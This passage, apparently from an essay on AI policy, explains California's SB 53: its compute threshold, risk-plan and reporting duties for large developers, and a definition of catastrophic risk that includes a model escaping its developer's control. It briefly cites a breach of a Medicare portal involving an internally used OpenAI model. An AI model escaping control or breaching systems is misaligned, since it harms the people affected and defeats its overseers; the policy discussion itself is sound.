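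Newsom signed SB 53 a year later to the day. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as less strict than the vetoed bill. Like that bill, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted the kind of threshold he had criticised. Legislators did address part of his objection. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) states that smaller models may need rules later, and requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

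The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that people could already get elsewhere in a similar form, which makes it close to a test of marginal risk.

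Developers must also publish each model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a system's intended purpose helps determine whether the duties apply. In California, a developer that forbids its customers to make weapons with its model must still assess the risk that they will.

SB 53's largest concession is that it lets each developer write its own plan. It does not require a particular safeguard or a way to shut a model down, and it lets a company release a dangerous model if its plan allows that. Someone who accepts the regulatory claim could support much of this, and Ng himself asked for more transparency from companies that reach many people. But he would presumably still object to deciding which companies to regulate by how much computing they use.

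Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most incidents count only if they involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have qualified. But large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. OpenAI used the model behind the breach only internally, so rules on what customers may do with AI would not have applied to the breach.
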